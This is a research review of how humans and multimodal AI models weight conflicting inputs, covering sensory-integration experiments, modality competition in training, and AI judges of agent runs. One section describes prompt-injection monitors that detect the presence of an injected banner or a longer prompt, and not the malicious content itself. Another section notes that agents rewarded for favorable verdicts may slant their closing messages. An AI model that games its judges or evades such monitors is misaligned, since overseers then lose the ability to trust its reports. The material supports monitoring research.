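Rock and Victor (1964), in *Vision and Touch*, asked people to grasp an object while looking at it through a distorting lens. Hershberger and Misceo (1996) describe the size test in *Touch dominates haptic estimates of discordant visual-haptic size*. People held a 25-millimeter plastic square through a silk cloth, which hid their hand, and viewed it for five seconds through a lens that made it look smaller. By sight alone, the square looked 15.8 millimeters wide. People who had both seen and held it then chose a match by touch from a set of squares they could not see, and their choices averaged 16.2 millimeters. Touch had shifted their answers only about 4% of the way from the seen size to the felt size, and they noticed nothing unusual.

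Psychologists called this visual capture. In 1983 Morton Heller showed that sight's dominance over touch, which had seemed to be a general rule, depends on how well people can see. According to *Effects of Haptic Information on the Perception of Dynamic 3-D Movement*, Heller blurred people's view with stained glass, which reduced the influence of sight, and other experiments have also found that touch dominates when sight is the less reliable sense.

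Which sense dominates can also depend on how people give their answer. Hershberger and Misceo had 72 students hold squares while viewing them through a lens that halved their apparent size. The students mostly relied on sight when choosing a match by eye and on touch when choosing one by touch, even if they learned which kind of match to make only after examining the square. Hershberger and Misceo suspect that Rock and Victor's participants, who had no reason to pay attention to what they felt, ignored it and later chose squares by touch to match the size they had seen. Making repeated estimates encourages people to notice what they feel. In a 1966 study by Klein, 18-year-olds made four estimates each and averaged 0.14 on a scale from 0 (relying only on touch) to 1 (relying only on sight).

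### Measuring the weights

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks (2002) measured how much sight and touch each contribute to judgments of height. Four people judged the height of a virtual bar, which they saw as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt through two devices that pushed back against the thumb and index finger. To make sight less reliable, the experimenters scattered the dots in depth. Ernst and Bülthoff explain in *Merging the senses into a robust percept* that testing whether people combine senses ideally requires measuring the reliability of each sense on its own, which is easier for sight and touch than for two visual cues.

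The participants therefore began by using one sense at a time to compare a 55-millimeter bar with taller and shorter ones. The experimenters recorded the threshold, the height difference at which people picked the taller bar 84% of the time. Squared thresholds are proportional to error variances, so they can replace the variances in the reliability-weighting formula. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's approximate thresholds.

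| Visual noise | Threshold, sight alone | Threshold, touch alone | Predicted weight on sight | Predicted threshold, both senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% of height | 8.5% | 82% | 3.6% |
| Highest level | 20% | 8.5% | 15% | 7.8% |

Then people saw and felt the bar together, with seen and felt heights that differed by up to 6 millimeters. If people weight the senses ideally, a bar that looks 58 millimeters tall and feels 52 should seem as tall as an ordinary bar of 56.9 millimeters when the image is clear, and 52.9 millimeters when it is very noisy. As the image got noisier, people's matches shifted from the seen height toward the felt height much as the formula predicted. Their thresholds with both senses were also close to the prediction. No one noticed the conflicts. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial and each bar lasted one second, so people must have adjusted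 the weights within that second.

The brain may not need to calculate any variances to do this. Ernst and Banks suggest that each sense activates a population of neurons tuned to different heights. A clear image produces a narrow peak of activity around one height, and a noisy image produces a broad one. Multiplying the visual and tactile patterns point by point gives a new peak that lies closer to the narrower one. A system can therefore weight evidence by reliability even if no part of it estimates reliability. So the lack of such a part in a vision-language model doesn't by itself mean that the model weights its inputs badly.

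Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, ran a similar test with sight and sound. People saw brief blobs of light, heard clicks, or got both, and judged which of two presentations was further to the left. The typical error with light alone ranged from about 1 degree for the smallest blobs to about 20 degrees for the largest, and with the click alone it was about 6 degrees. When the light and the click were placed up to 10 degrees apart, people located the event near the light if the blobs were small, as an audience does with a ventriloquist's puppet. They located it near the click if the blobs were at their largest, and about halfway between if the blobs were medium-sized.

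If people relied on the light in some trials and the click in others, their average answers would be the same as if they combined the two, so Alais and Burr also checked whether people became more precise. For each of six observers, they chose blobs of light that the observer could locate about as well as the click. An ideal observer who combined the two would then reduce their typical error by a factor of 1.414. With both senses, the observers' errors were smaller than their average single-sense error by a factor of 1.425.

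The group also did better with both senses than with the better single sense, a stricter comparison, but for most individual observers the gain was too small to confirm statistically. Even under the best conditions for combining the senses, a second sense cut the typical error by only about 30%.

### Departures from the ideal

Battaglia, Jacobs and Aslin (2003), in *Bayesian integration of visual and auditory signals for spatial localization*, had ten people locate an event from a noise burst in headphones and a visual bump made of dots, placed 3 degrees apart. As the experimenters randomized more of the dots, the average weight people gave to sight fell from about 0.8 to about 0.5. The weight was predicted to fall, but at every level of visual noise people relied on sight more than their errors with each sense alone justified.

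Alais and Burr suggest several possible reasons why their own observers showed no such bias. In the earlier study the visual signal was always to the left of the sound, so people could have gradually recalibrated one sense to the other. Alais and Burr's observers had also practiced extensively with sound alone and been told to imagine a ball hitting the screen. The bias toward sight may therefore depend partly on training and instructions.

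It is also unclear whether the bias did any harm. Battaglia and colleagues did not report how precise people were when using both senses together, and an excessive weight does harm only if it is more than twice the ideal weight.

Sound can also distort what people see. Ernst and Bülthoff describe an experiment by Shams, Kamitani and Shimojo in which people watched a single flash accompanied by one or more beeps. With two beeps, they often reported two flashes. Hearing is usually better than sight for timing, so it makes sense for it to influence a count of rapid events, but here the beeps led people to miscount a flash they could see clearly.

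In the McGurk effect, sight changes what people hear. Harry McGurk and John MacDonald (1976) dubbed the syllable "ba" onto a film of a face saying "ga", and most adults heard "da", which was in neither the sound nor the picture. Anyone who closed their eyes would hear "ba" again. The mismatch between the voice and the lips causes this error. When the two match, watching a speaker's mouth makes speech easier to understand in a noisy room.

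People differ in how much weight they give to sound and lip movements. In 2010 Jean-Luc Schwartz reanalyzed data on the McGurk effect and found that a model with separate weights for each listener explained the data better than one with the same weights for everyone. Barua and colleagues cite this result and the bias found by Battaglia and colleagues as reasons for letting the weights vary in their model of how AI systems combine text and images.

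People sometimes fail to use a second cue at all. In *How vision and self-motion combine or compete during path reproduction*, adults gained no precision from an added visual cue, even though it was more reliable than their sense of their own movement. Children aged 10 and 11 combined the two almost ideally. *Both optical and rheological properties contribute to viscosity judgements* reports that people who could both see and stir a liquid did not always judge its thickness better than people who could only do one. They saw the liquid on a screen but stirred it in a jar, which may have kept them from treating the two as one object.

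### Losing the separate cues

A person who combines two cues into one impression may no longer be able to tell what each cue showed. *Newly learned shape–color associations show signatures of reliability-weighted averaging without forced fusion* describes the usual test, in which people do a task that is easier with one cue than with an average of two. The two cues differ from a reference in opposite directions, so averaging them makes the difference seem smaller. If people can still attend to either cue, they will do as well as they would with that cue alone; otherwise they will do worse. The study found that people averaged a newly learned cue with a familiar one but could still use them separately.

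Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002), in *Combining sensory information*, ran such a test with three objects, two of them identical and one different. In one version, people judged size by sight and touch. In the other, they judged the slant of a surface from its texture and from disparity, the small difference between the images in the two eyes. The odd object could differ from the others in the same direction on both cues or in opposite directions. If people kept only the average of the two cues, they could not detect an odd object whose opposite differences canceled out.

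When the cues agreed, people did better with two than with one. When two visual cues to slant disagreed, people did worse than they would have with either cue alone. The loss was much smaller when one cue came from sight and the other from touch. Hillis and colleagues concluded that combining cues is mandatory within vision but not between vision and touch.

Hospedales and Vijayakumar (2009), in *Multisensory Oddity Detection as Bayesian Inference*, think the data support only the weaker conclusion that cues within vision have a stronger tendency to fuse. If people kept only the average, they should miss even very large differences that canceled out, but they detected the larger differences, even within vision. Hospedales and Vijayakumar fit the results of both versions with a model in which the observer also considers whether the two cues belong together.

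*Flexible integration of visual cues in adolescents with autism spectrum disorder*, a later study by Bedford and colleagues, found a similar loss of precision in adolescents, who judged whether two surfaces had the same slant, again using texture and disparity. In the conflicting condition, one cue indicated a difference of 12.5 degrees in one direction and the other indicated the same difference in the opposite direction, so weighting them equally would give an average of zero. *The Integration of Occlusion and Disparity Information for Judging Depth* reports that typically developing adolescents judged slant more precisely when the two cues agreed, but less precisely when they conflicted. Autistic adolescents also benefited from agreement but did not show the same loss from conflict, which suggests that a person can combine cues selectively.

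### Do people fuse less as the conflict grows?

An ideal observer stops combining two cues once they disagree so much that they probably have different causes. Ernst and Banks could not test this because the seen and felt heights in their experiment never differed by more than 11%. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) varied the distance between a seen object and a felt one. People combined sight and touch almost ideally when the objects were in the same place, but their judgments were less precise when the objects were apart.

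*The influence of intersensory discrepancy on visuo-haptic integration* tested adults and six-year-olds with two sizes of conflict between sight and touch. Participants held objects and judged their length while viewing them through lenses that changed the apparent length by a factor of 1.25 or 1.5. A model that combines both senses in every judgment predicted both groups' precision at the smaller factor but not at the larger one. At the larger factor, the children relied almost entirely on sight, while the adults' average judgments still reflected both senses. The adults may have been switching between the senses from one trial to the next.

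So people combine evidence from different senses less as the conflict grows, as Körding and colleagues' model also predicts for sight and sound. But what people believe about where the evidence comes from can also determine whether they combine it. Rock and Victor's participants accepted a square that looked little more than 60% as wide as it felt, presumably because they had good reason to think they were looking at the object in their hand. Hershberger and Misceo describe work by Miller (1972) in which people felt one shape behind a panel and saw another in front. Miller concluded that this creates a real conflict only if the experimenter tells people that they are seeing and feeling halves of the same object.

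### Interviews that made predictions worse

Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, asked students to predict two fellow students' grade averages for the coming semester. They had background information on both, including previous grades, and interviewed one of the two, asking whatever they liked. The interview made predictions less accurate. Predictions correlated at about 0.6 with actual grades without an interview, but only about 0.3 with one. Previous grades alone correlated at about 0.65.

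Suppose that an interview reveals nothing about grades. A student who gives previous grades and the impression from the interview equal weight, on the same scale, will reduce a correlation of 0.65 to $0.65/\sqrt{2} = 0.46$. To reduce it to 0.3, the student would have to give the impression almost twice the weight of previous grades. The students may not have reasoned like this, but the calculation shows that the result requires a large error in weighting.

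In some of the interviews, the interviewee secretly answered at random. The interviewers were just as confident in their impressions as they were after real answers. In a further experiment, people who only watched an interview with random answers also tended to make sense of it. In another, participants said they would prefer even a random interview to none. The study is about free-form interviews, and research on hiring has generally found that interviews with fixed questions and scoring rules predict performance better.

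More material can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. In a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, psychologists and students read a case history in four installments and answered the same questions about the patient after each. Their accuracy barely changed, from 26% to 28%, but their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, so they became much more overconfident.

### Detecting lies from pictures, sound and text

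Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from over 200 documents on how well people tell lies from truths without special equipment. People were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so they tended to believe what they heard.

People judging from silent video whether someone was lying did little better than chance. With sound, they were right about 54% of the time, whether or not they could also see the speaker, and video with sound had no clear advantage over a written transcript. One likely reason that seeing the speaker didn't help is that many of the visible signs people associate with lying, such as avoiding eye contact, have little connection with it. Speakers can also control much of how they look, and honest people may look nervous if they fear that nobody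 will believe them.

These averages show that a channel can seem very informative to the person watching and still add nothing measurable to the words, though they don't show that pictures do harm.

### Irrelevant facts and unnecessary descriptions

*The Dilution Effect* (Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley, 1981) found that irrelevant facts weaken people's response to relevant ones. In a typical experiment, people who read that a student studies 31 hours a week predict high grades. People who also read facts unrelated to grades, such as how often the student plays tennis, predict grades closer to average.

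One explanation is that people average evidence when they should add it. In the earlier screenshot example, a likelihood ratio of 4 should raise the chance of success from 50% to 80%. An irrelevant fact contributes log-odds of zero, so adding it changes nothing. If a judge instead averages the two log-odds, the combined likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2 and the estimated chance of success falls from 80% to 67%.

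Most of these experiments use imaginary people, so there are no real grades to compare with the predictions. The experiments show that irrelevant facts change judgments, but not that the judgments become less accurate. Dilution is a form of underreaction, so it could improve a prediction that was too extreme, but it harms one that was about right.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether dilution is a mistake. In conversation, people normally mention only what matters, so a participant may reasonably assume that the experimenter included the detail about tennis for a reason. Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger (1996) tested this explanation and concluded that dilution comes partly from such conversational habits and partly from biased judgment.

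A description can interfere with judgment even when people write it themselves. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, note that describing a face in words makes it harder to recognize afterward, and that the size of this effect depends on when people write the description. In a large replication from 2014, people watched a film of a robbery and later tried to pick out the robber. Describing the robber right after the film lowered the share of correct choices by about 4 percentage points, while doing so 20 minutes later, shortly before the lineup, lowered it by about 16. The descriptions did this harm even though they gave viewers no outside information.

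### Judging a music contest without hearing it

In *Sight over Sound in the Judgment of Music Performance*, Chia-Jung Tsay (2013) gave people six-second clips of the three finalists in classical music competitions and asked them to pick the actual winner. People got sound only, silent video, or video with sound. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Judges | Sound only | Silent video | Video with sound |
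|---|---|---|---|
| Without musical training | 29% | 46% | 35% |
| Professional musicians | 26% | 47% | 30% |

Adding sound to the picture lowered the score by about 11 points for untrained judges and about 17 for professionals. Most participants had said beforehand that sound was the most important thing in judging music, so a plausible explanation is that they gave it too much weight when they had both channels. Adding the picture to the sound raised the score slightly.

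Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018) reproduced the preference for sight over sound but argued that the effect is hard to interpret. One difficulty is that the correct answer is the original jury's decision, and the jury could see the performers. If stage presence influenced the jury, silent video would help people predict its decision without helping them judge who played best. All three musicians were also finalists, so the differences in sound were probably small, and the clips lasted only six seconds. The sound made people worse at predicting who won, but the experiment can't show that it made them worse at judging music.

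### What carries over to AI judges

The method used in the perception experiments also suits AI judges. Researchers can measure a judge's errors with each channel alone, calculate how well an ideal observer would do with both, and compare that with the judge's actual score. They can also blur the screenshots or corrupt the text to see whether the judge relies more on the clearer channel. Without this test, they can't tell whether a judge that follows the text on clean inputs is biased toward text or the text is better evidence.

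The question asked probably affects which channel an AI judge relies on, too. Students in Hershberger and Misceo's experiment followed sight or touch depending on the kind of answer they had to give. An AI judge might likewise give the screenshot more weight when asked what the page shows than when asked whether the agent did its job. Any report that one channel dominates should therefore include the prompt used.

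The weights people give to their senses are a poor guide to the weights an AI model will give to its inputs. People spend years looking at the things they touch, with constant feedback about errors, while a vision-language model learns from whatever images and text its developers collect. The fusion of cues within human vision also doesn't imply that a model will fuse an action log with an accessibility tree just because both are text. The two enter the model as separate tokens, and the model can still attend to either one.

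The interview and lie-detection studies are a closer comparison for the agent's own words. The errors in a blurred image or a faint click are noise, whereas a job applicant who wants a favorable judgment chooses which stories to tell, and a liar who wants to be believed chooses what to say and how to look while saying it. An agent whose training rewards favorable verdicts is in a similar position when it writes its closing message, so a weight measured on last year's agents may be wrong for this year's.

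A channel can also do harm when nobody is trying to deceive. The random interviews contained no strategy and no information, yet the interviewers still formed confident impressions from them. Watching someone else's interview instead of conducting it gave little protection, and an AI judge that reads a finished trajectory is in the same position as those observers.

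## Training studies: why a model given two inputs may learn to use only one

A model trained on two inputs could learn to ignore one of them by setting its weights on that input to zero. Training often fails to find this solution, even when ignoring that input would make the model more accurate.

### When a joint model loses to a single input

Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognize 400 kinds of human action in Kinetics, a dataset of about 260,000 videos. The possible inputs were the video frames, the sound and the optical flow, a map of how each part of the picture moves between frames. Each input had its own encoder, a network that turns raw input into a list of features. A final classifier took the features from all the encoders as its input.

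| Inputs | Joint network | Best single input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames and sound | 71.4% | 72.6% (frames) | −1.2 |
| Frames and flow | 71.3% | 72.6% (frames) | −1.3 |
| Sound and flow | 58.3% | 62.1% (flow) | −3.8 |
| All three | 70.0% | 72.6% (frames) | −2.6 |

Adding flow to the frames lowered accuracy by about as much as adding sound did, even though flow alone scored 62.1% and sound alone only 19.7%. This suggests that the weakness of the extra input alone doesn't explain the drop.

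The joint networks usually fit the training videos better than the best single-input network but did worse on new videos. They had overfitted, meaning they had learned patterns that hold only in the training examples. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the joint network's larger number of parameters (nearly twice as many with frames and sound as with frames alone) and to its encoders overfitting at different speeds. The sound encoder overfits the most, but stopping training early to prevent this leaves the frame encoder undertrained.

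Their remedy, Gradient-Blending, adds a separate training loss for each encoder to the joint loss. It weights each loss in proportion to $G/O^2$, where $G$ is how much the network improves on held-out videos over a stretch of training and $O$ is how much its overfitting grows. The formula resembles reliability weighting, with overfitting in place of noise. For a model trained on frames and sound, the weights were 0.63 for the frame loss, 0.36 for the joint loss and only 0.014 for the sound loss. Accuracy rose to 74.7%, about two points above frames alone, so the sound contained useful information that ordinary joint training had failed to use.

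Ordinary joint training can also help. On a set of videos labeled by the sounds in them, a model trained jointly on sound and frames reached a mean average precision of 36.5, compared with 29.1 for sound alone and 22.1 for frames alone. The two inputs were much closer in usefulness on these videos, and the theory of cue combination predicts the largest gains when inputs are similarly useful.

### How one input crowds out another

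A joint model can also fail to learn to use one of its inputs properly. Suppose a judge adds the scores from a text encoder and a screenshot encoder, and the sum gives a probability $p$ for the correct verdict. The usual training loss is $-\log p$, and the update to each encoder is proportional to $1-p$.

At the start, $p$ is about 0.5. If the agent's closing message is easy to read and usually true, the text encoder learns quickly and may soon raise $p$ to 0.95 on most runs. On those runs, the factor $1-p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05 for both encoders, so the screenshot encoder gets a tenth of its original training signal even though it has learned almost nothing. The signal stays strong only on runs where the text points to the wrong label. If there are few such runs, the screenshot encoder may memorize them instead of learning what a failed run looks like.

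*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves that something like this happens in a simplified network. The network passes each of two inputs through a one-layer encoder and adds the results. Every class has a characteristic feature in each input, but that feature is too weak to identify the class in a small share of examples ($\mu_1$ for the first input and $\mu_2$ for the second). The network is trained by gradient descent from small random weights.

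Early in training, the strength $\Gamma$ with which an encoder detects a feature grows roughly as

$$\Gamma_{t+1} \approx \Gamma_t + \eta A\,\Gamma_t^{\,q-1}, \qquad q \ge 3,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is roughly constant. Because growth speeds up as $\Gamma$ rises, a small head start becomes a large lead. With $q=3$ and equal $A$, an encoder that starts at 0.011 reaches 1 when a rival that started at 0.010 has only reached about 0.1. The training error then falls, and the rival stays far behind until training is nearly complete.

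The network therefore ends up using only one input for each class. If input 1 wins with probability $p_1$ and input 2 with probability $p_2$, the error on new examples is about

$$p_1\mu_1 + p_2\mu_2.$$

Suppose the first input is too weak in 2% of examples and the second in 10%, and the joint network learns to use only the first for 70% of classes and only the second for the rest. Its error is then 4.4%, compared with 2% for a network trained on the first input alone. A network that used both inputs for every class could fail only when both were too weak, which would be 0.2% of examples if the weaknesses were independent. The joint network is more likely to learn to use the stronger input, but because its starting weights are random, it learns to use even a much weaker one for some classes.

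In an experiment on classifying items by picture and text, Huang and colleagues separately tested the two encoders from a jointly trained network. Both did worse than encoders trained alone. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) found the same for sound and video, and estimated that the video contributed almost no information of its own. In *SiMO* (2026), a perception system trained jointly on cameras and LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances) did worse than one trained on LiDAR alone. Depth is much easier to read from a laser scan than from a photograph, so the LiDAR encoder learned faster and dominated training.

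### What changes with large pretrained models

Huang and colleagues say their theorem does not cover models built on pretrained encoders, which learn useful features before they are combined. Most of today's vision-language models are built this way, and the evidence on them is more favorable.

*Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 combinations of model and dataset, most of them with pretrained encoders for text and images. In 26 of the 27, the joint model with both inputs did better than a model trained on text alone. But when the researchers removed the image, the joint model did worse than the text-only model. Removing the image lowered the joint models' F1 by an average of 4.7 points and by as much as 20.3.

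An ablation that removes a channel from a trained judge can make that channel look more valuable than it is. If a judge trained on screenshots and text loses five points without the screenshots, some of that loss may occur because it was trained with them. A judge trained on text alone might score only two points below the original judge with both inputs.

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text and images. At the largest training budget, the joint model had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, compared with 13.6 for a text-only model (lower perplexity means better text prediction). The joint model also generated slightly better images than an image-only model. Tong and colleagues conclude that competition between modalities comes from specific design choices, such as training on image captions, which differ from ordinary text, and making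 text and images share all the same weights.

A second group at Meta reached a similar conclusion about shared weights in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), using simplified text and images. Compared with training on text alone, perplexity was 0.27 higher when both modalities shared all weights. It was 0.21 lower when they shared the attention layers but each had its own feed-forward layers (the parts of the network that process tokens one at a time). At least for large models with suitable designs, these results contradict the argument in *SiMO* that competition is largely inevitable in joint training.

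Pretraining can cause a different problem. The Meta group trained models on text alone for up to 800 billion tokens, then gave all of them the same 200 billion tokens of mixed text and images. The longer a model had trained on text alone, the smaller the share of attention it later gave to images, a pattern the group calls "vision laziness". Attention is only a rough sign of how much a model uses an input. In a related experiment, models that were introduced to images later did worse on most visual tasks, but they had also seen fewer images in total. A judge built on a strong language model may therefore tend to rely on text from the start.

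### Reward models that learned to do without the picture

Training a judge on biased examples can strengthen that tendency. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that score answers to questions about images. They trained a vision-language model, InternVL2-8B, on pairs of answers to give the better answer in each pair a higher score. They trained a separate model on each of three datasets and tested each model on all three.

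The models picked the preferred answer 91.4% of the time on new pairs from the dataset they had trained on, but averaged only 68.1% on the other two datasets. Removing the images at test time lowered the 91.4% figure by only 2.8 points, and models that never saw an image in training or testing scored only 1.2 points below the standard ones. So the models could identify the preferred answer almost as well from the text alone.

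Length was one such clue. The preferred answer was longer in 68% of pairs in one dataset but only 31% in another, so a model that learned to favor length from the first would do badly on the second. Balancing the lengths lowered the text-only models' accuracy only a little, so they had also found subtler patterns. In the POVID dataset, the worse answers came from inserting errors into correct ones, which often added irrelevant description. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on new POVID pairs but 47.8%, slightly below chance, in one test on another dataset.

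To see how much the standard models relied on such patterns, the researchers split each unfamiliar test set by whether a text-only model got the pair right. The standard models, which had the images, were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. Some of those pairs may simply be hard for any model, but a model that relied mainly on the images should show a much smaller gap.

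The proposed fix trains a text-only copy alongside the main model and weights each training pair by

$$\frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{text}}+L_{\text{full}}},$$

where the $L$s are the two models' losses on that pair. A pair that the text-only copy finds easy, with a loss of 0.1 against 0.3 for the main model, gets a weight of 0.25. A pair that it gets badly wrong, with a loss of 1.5 against 0.5, gets 0.75. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, at a cost of about one point on familiar data.

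The shortcuts also made the reward models worse at selecting answers. When one standard reward model chose the best of 64 answers to each question, the chosen answers scored 39.9 on a general test of visual ability, compared with 43.4 without selection. With the fix, they scored 44.5. These results show that the models had learned to do without the images, not that the images did harm. The datasets consist of questions about pictures, so the figures may not apply to reward models for computer-use agents, such as the OS-Shepherd models discussed later.

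### A monitor that detected the banner

A monitor can also learn the wrong thing from a channel it does use. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested a monitor for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. The monitor was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal activations of the agent's model. In recorded runs of web tasks, the researchers pasted a banner with a malicious instruction onto one screenshot per run and trained the probe to distinguish the steps with the banner from clean ones.

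The researchers scored the probe by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The probe reached 0.998, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The researchers then changed the banner's contents but kept its position, font and color.

| Banner content | AUC against clean steps | AUC of malicious banner against this one |
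|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Colored rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe separated gibberish banners from clean steps as well as it separated attack banners from clean steps, and it could not tell gibberish from attacks. It seems to have learned mainly that a banner with text was present. However, it ranked malicious banners above harmless instructions more often than not, which leaves some doubt, and the results are imprecise because there were only 20 test runs. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*, the version of the study presented at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, therefore does not go as far as saying that the probe ignores content.

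For attacks hidden in text, Li, Fan and Zhuang exposed the problem with an even simpler check. They trained a baseline on four numbers: the step's position in the run, the length of the run, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than in the clean version of the same step. Because every inserted attack made the prompt longer, the baseline reached an AUC of 1.000. The probe, which used over 100,000 numbers, scored 0.705 on attacks in the accessibility tree and 0.771 on attacks in tool outputs. A real monitor would have no clean version to compare with, but the result shows that the test could be passed without detecting anything malicious. The same baseline scored only 0.614 on the banners, which add almost no tokens, so the shortcut there became visible only when the banners were altered.

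*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) found similar shortcuts in probes for six text-only agents. It reduced them by also training the probes on clean versions of the attacked steps and on harmless text in the same format as the attacks. With the same classifier, the median share of clean versions wrongly flagged fell from 59% to 17%, and the share of harmless look-alikes from 95% to 11%. The probes still caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications absent from the training data, false alarms stayed low, but the new probes flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks, down from 89%.

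### Not learned, or learned but not used

A judge whose accuracy barely changes when it loses the screenshots may never have learned to read them, or it may read them well but give them too little weight in its verdict. Removing the screenshots can't show which explanation is right. The same ambiguity arises with robot policies that ignore a cue, including some in the next section.

A better test is to ask the judge a question that can be answered only from the screenshot, such as "How many items are in the cart?" If the judge answers correctly but still accepts runs that the screenshot shows to have failed, it gives the screenshot too little weight. If it can't answer, either it never learned to read such screenshots or shrinking the image removed the detail.

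Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, ran this kind of test on models that choose the better of two answers about an image. Removing the image changed their accuracy by less than five points, and GPT-4o's fell only from 66.5% to 65.5% on one benchmark. In one example, the question is about a park's name, which can't be determined from the image. One answer says so and the other invents a name. The judge prefers the invented name, even though the same model answers correctly when asked the question directly. This happened often. The judges favored the more informative answer, and their accuracy was 41 to 59 points lower when that answer was wrong.

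Researchers can't question a reward model that returns only a number, but they can freeze it and train a small classifier to recover a fact from its activations, such as whether the cart is empty. The banner study shows that this classifier also needs matched examples, or it may succeed by using some other difference between the screenshots.

A judge that never learned to read a channel needs more or different training, but one that reads the channel and weights it badly may need only a change of procedure. Zou and colleagues had judges first correct the candidate answers against the image and then compare the originals with the corrected version. This improved performance by up to 9.8% without retraining.

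## Experiments that set text against image in AI models

The simplest way to measure how a trained model weights its inputs is to give it inputs that disagree, as Ernst and Banks did with sight and touch. Researchers calculate the ideal weights from the model's errors with each input alone, then give it both inputs with slightly different values and estimate the actual weights from its answers. If a picture puts a marker at 0.50 on a ruler, a sentence puts it at 0.60 and the model answers 0.58, the model gave the sentence 80% of the weight. Models also make ordinary errors, so researchers use hundreds of trials to estimate the weights.

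Researchers need both the weights and a correct answer to compare with to tell whether the second cue did harm, and not every experiment of this kind has a correct answer.

### A near-perfect text and a poorer picture

Ma and colleagues gave nine models three tasks in text, as an image, or in both forms at once. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, and the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path (the maze task). The text version was a drawing made of keyboard characters for the first two tasks and a long description of the path for the maze task. Each task had a right answer, and the text and image showed the same stimulus, with no deliberate conflict between them.

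Llama-4 Maverick did better with both inputs than with either alone on all three tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did so on only two. GPT-5 Mini combined its inputs poorly, especially in the maze task, where its error was 0.01 with text alone and 0.2 with the image alone. On this scale, 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from always answering with the middle of the range. Most models did worse on the maze task with text than with the image. GPT-5 Mini was the exception, probably because its developer does not let users fully turn off its reasoning.

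These two figures are enough to calculate when the image starts to hurt. If the errors are unbiased and independent, the ideal weight on the image is

$$\frac{0.01^2}{0.01^2+0.2^2} \approx 0.25\%,$$

and the image does harm at anything above about twice that.

| Weight on image | Error with both inputs |
|---|---|
| 0 (text alone) | 0.0100 |
| 0.25% (ideal) | 0.00999 |
| 0.5% | 0.0100 |
| 5% | 0.014 |
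| 10% | 0.022 |
| 50% | 0.100 |

Even a perfectly weighted image would have reduced the error by only about a tenth of one percent, and even a 10% weight would have more than doubled it. The 0.01 is rounded, so the true limit could be from 0.1% to 1.1%, but that hardly changes the conclusion. Ma and colleagues report that GPT-5 Mini's results with both inputs did not match what a near-zero weight on the image would produce, so the image was still affecting its answers. The model would very likely have done better without it. A judge is in much the same position when it can read an exact count in an action log but also gets a screenshot that it reads less well.

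GPT-5 Mini adjusted by the wrong amount, but models often adjust in the right direction. When the researchers blurred the pictures in the line-ratio task, many models gave them less weight. Misleading text generally increased errors in one condition, where the prompt gave a deliberately wrong range for earlier observations.

Llama-4 Maverick, however, did better than a reliability-weighted average of its own text-only and image-only answers. That average is a useful benchmark but not an upper limit, because it only combines two finished answers. A model that has both inputs could also use one to read the other more accurately.

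### Weights that move too little

Xie and Alanwar varied the reliability of the text as well as the image. Six open-weight models estimated the position of a marker on a ruler from 0 to 1. The image showed the marker as a blob, at six levels of blur and noise. A sentence gave the marker's position at six levels of precision, from an exact value to a range covering half the ruler. In the conflict trials, the positions given by the image and the sentence differed by 0.05 or 0.10.

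For each of the 36 combinations, the researchers compared the model's weight on the image with the ideal weight. Plotted against the ideal weight, the model's weight would have a slope of 1 if the model adjusted perfectly for reliability and 0 if it did not adjust for reliability at all.

| Model | Slope, sentence treated as a range | Slope, sentence treated as a noisy reading |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.82 | 0.99 |
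| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.11 | 0.23 |

The two columns differ because the ideal depends on how the sentence is interpreted. "Between 0.4 and 0.6" rules out positions outside that range but does not make 0.5 more likely than other positions within it, so if the picture clearly shows 0.55, the best answer is about 0.55. The usual formula treats the sentence as a noisy reading centered on 0.5, which pulls the answer toward 0.5. The first column fits the wording better, and by that measure the models adjusted at 11 to 82% of the ideal rate. The two models that were worst at reading the ruler also had the lowest slopes.

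Averages hide how the models arrived at these weights. Between 39 and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range, so a weight of 0.3 on the image often meant that the model copied the text most of the time and read the picture in the remaining trials. Switching like this can be costly. Suppose the picture alone gives a typical error of 0.02 and the sentence gives a range 0.2 wide, with the true position equally likely to be anywhere in it. The midpoint is then typically off by 0.058. A model that copies it on 60% of trials and reads the picture on the rest has a typical error of

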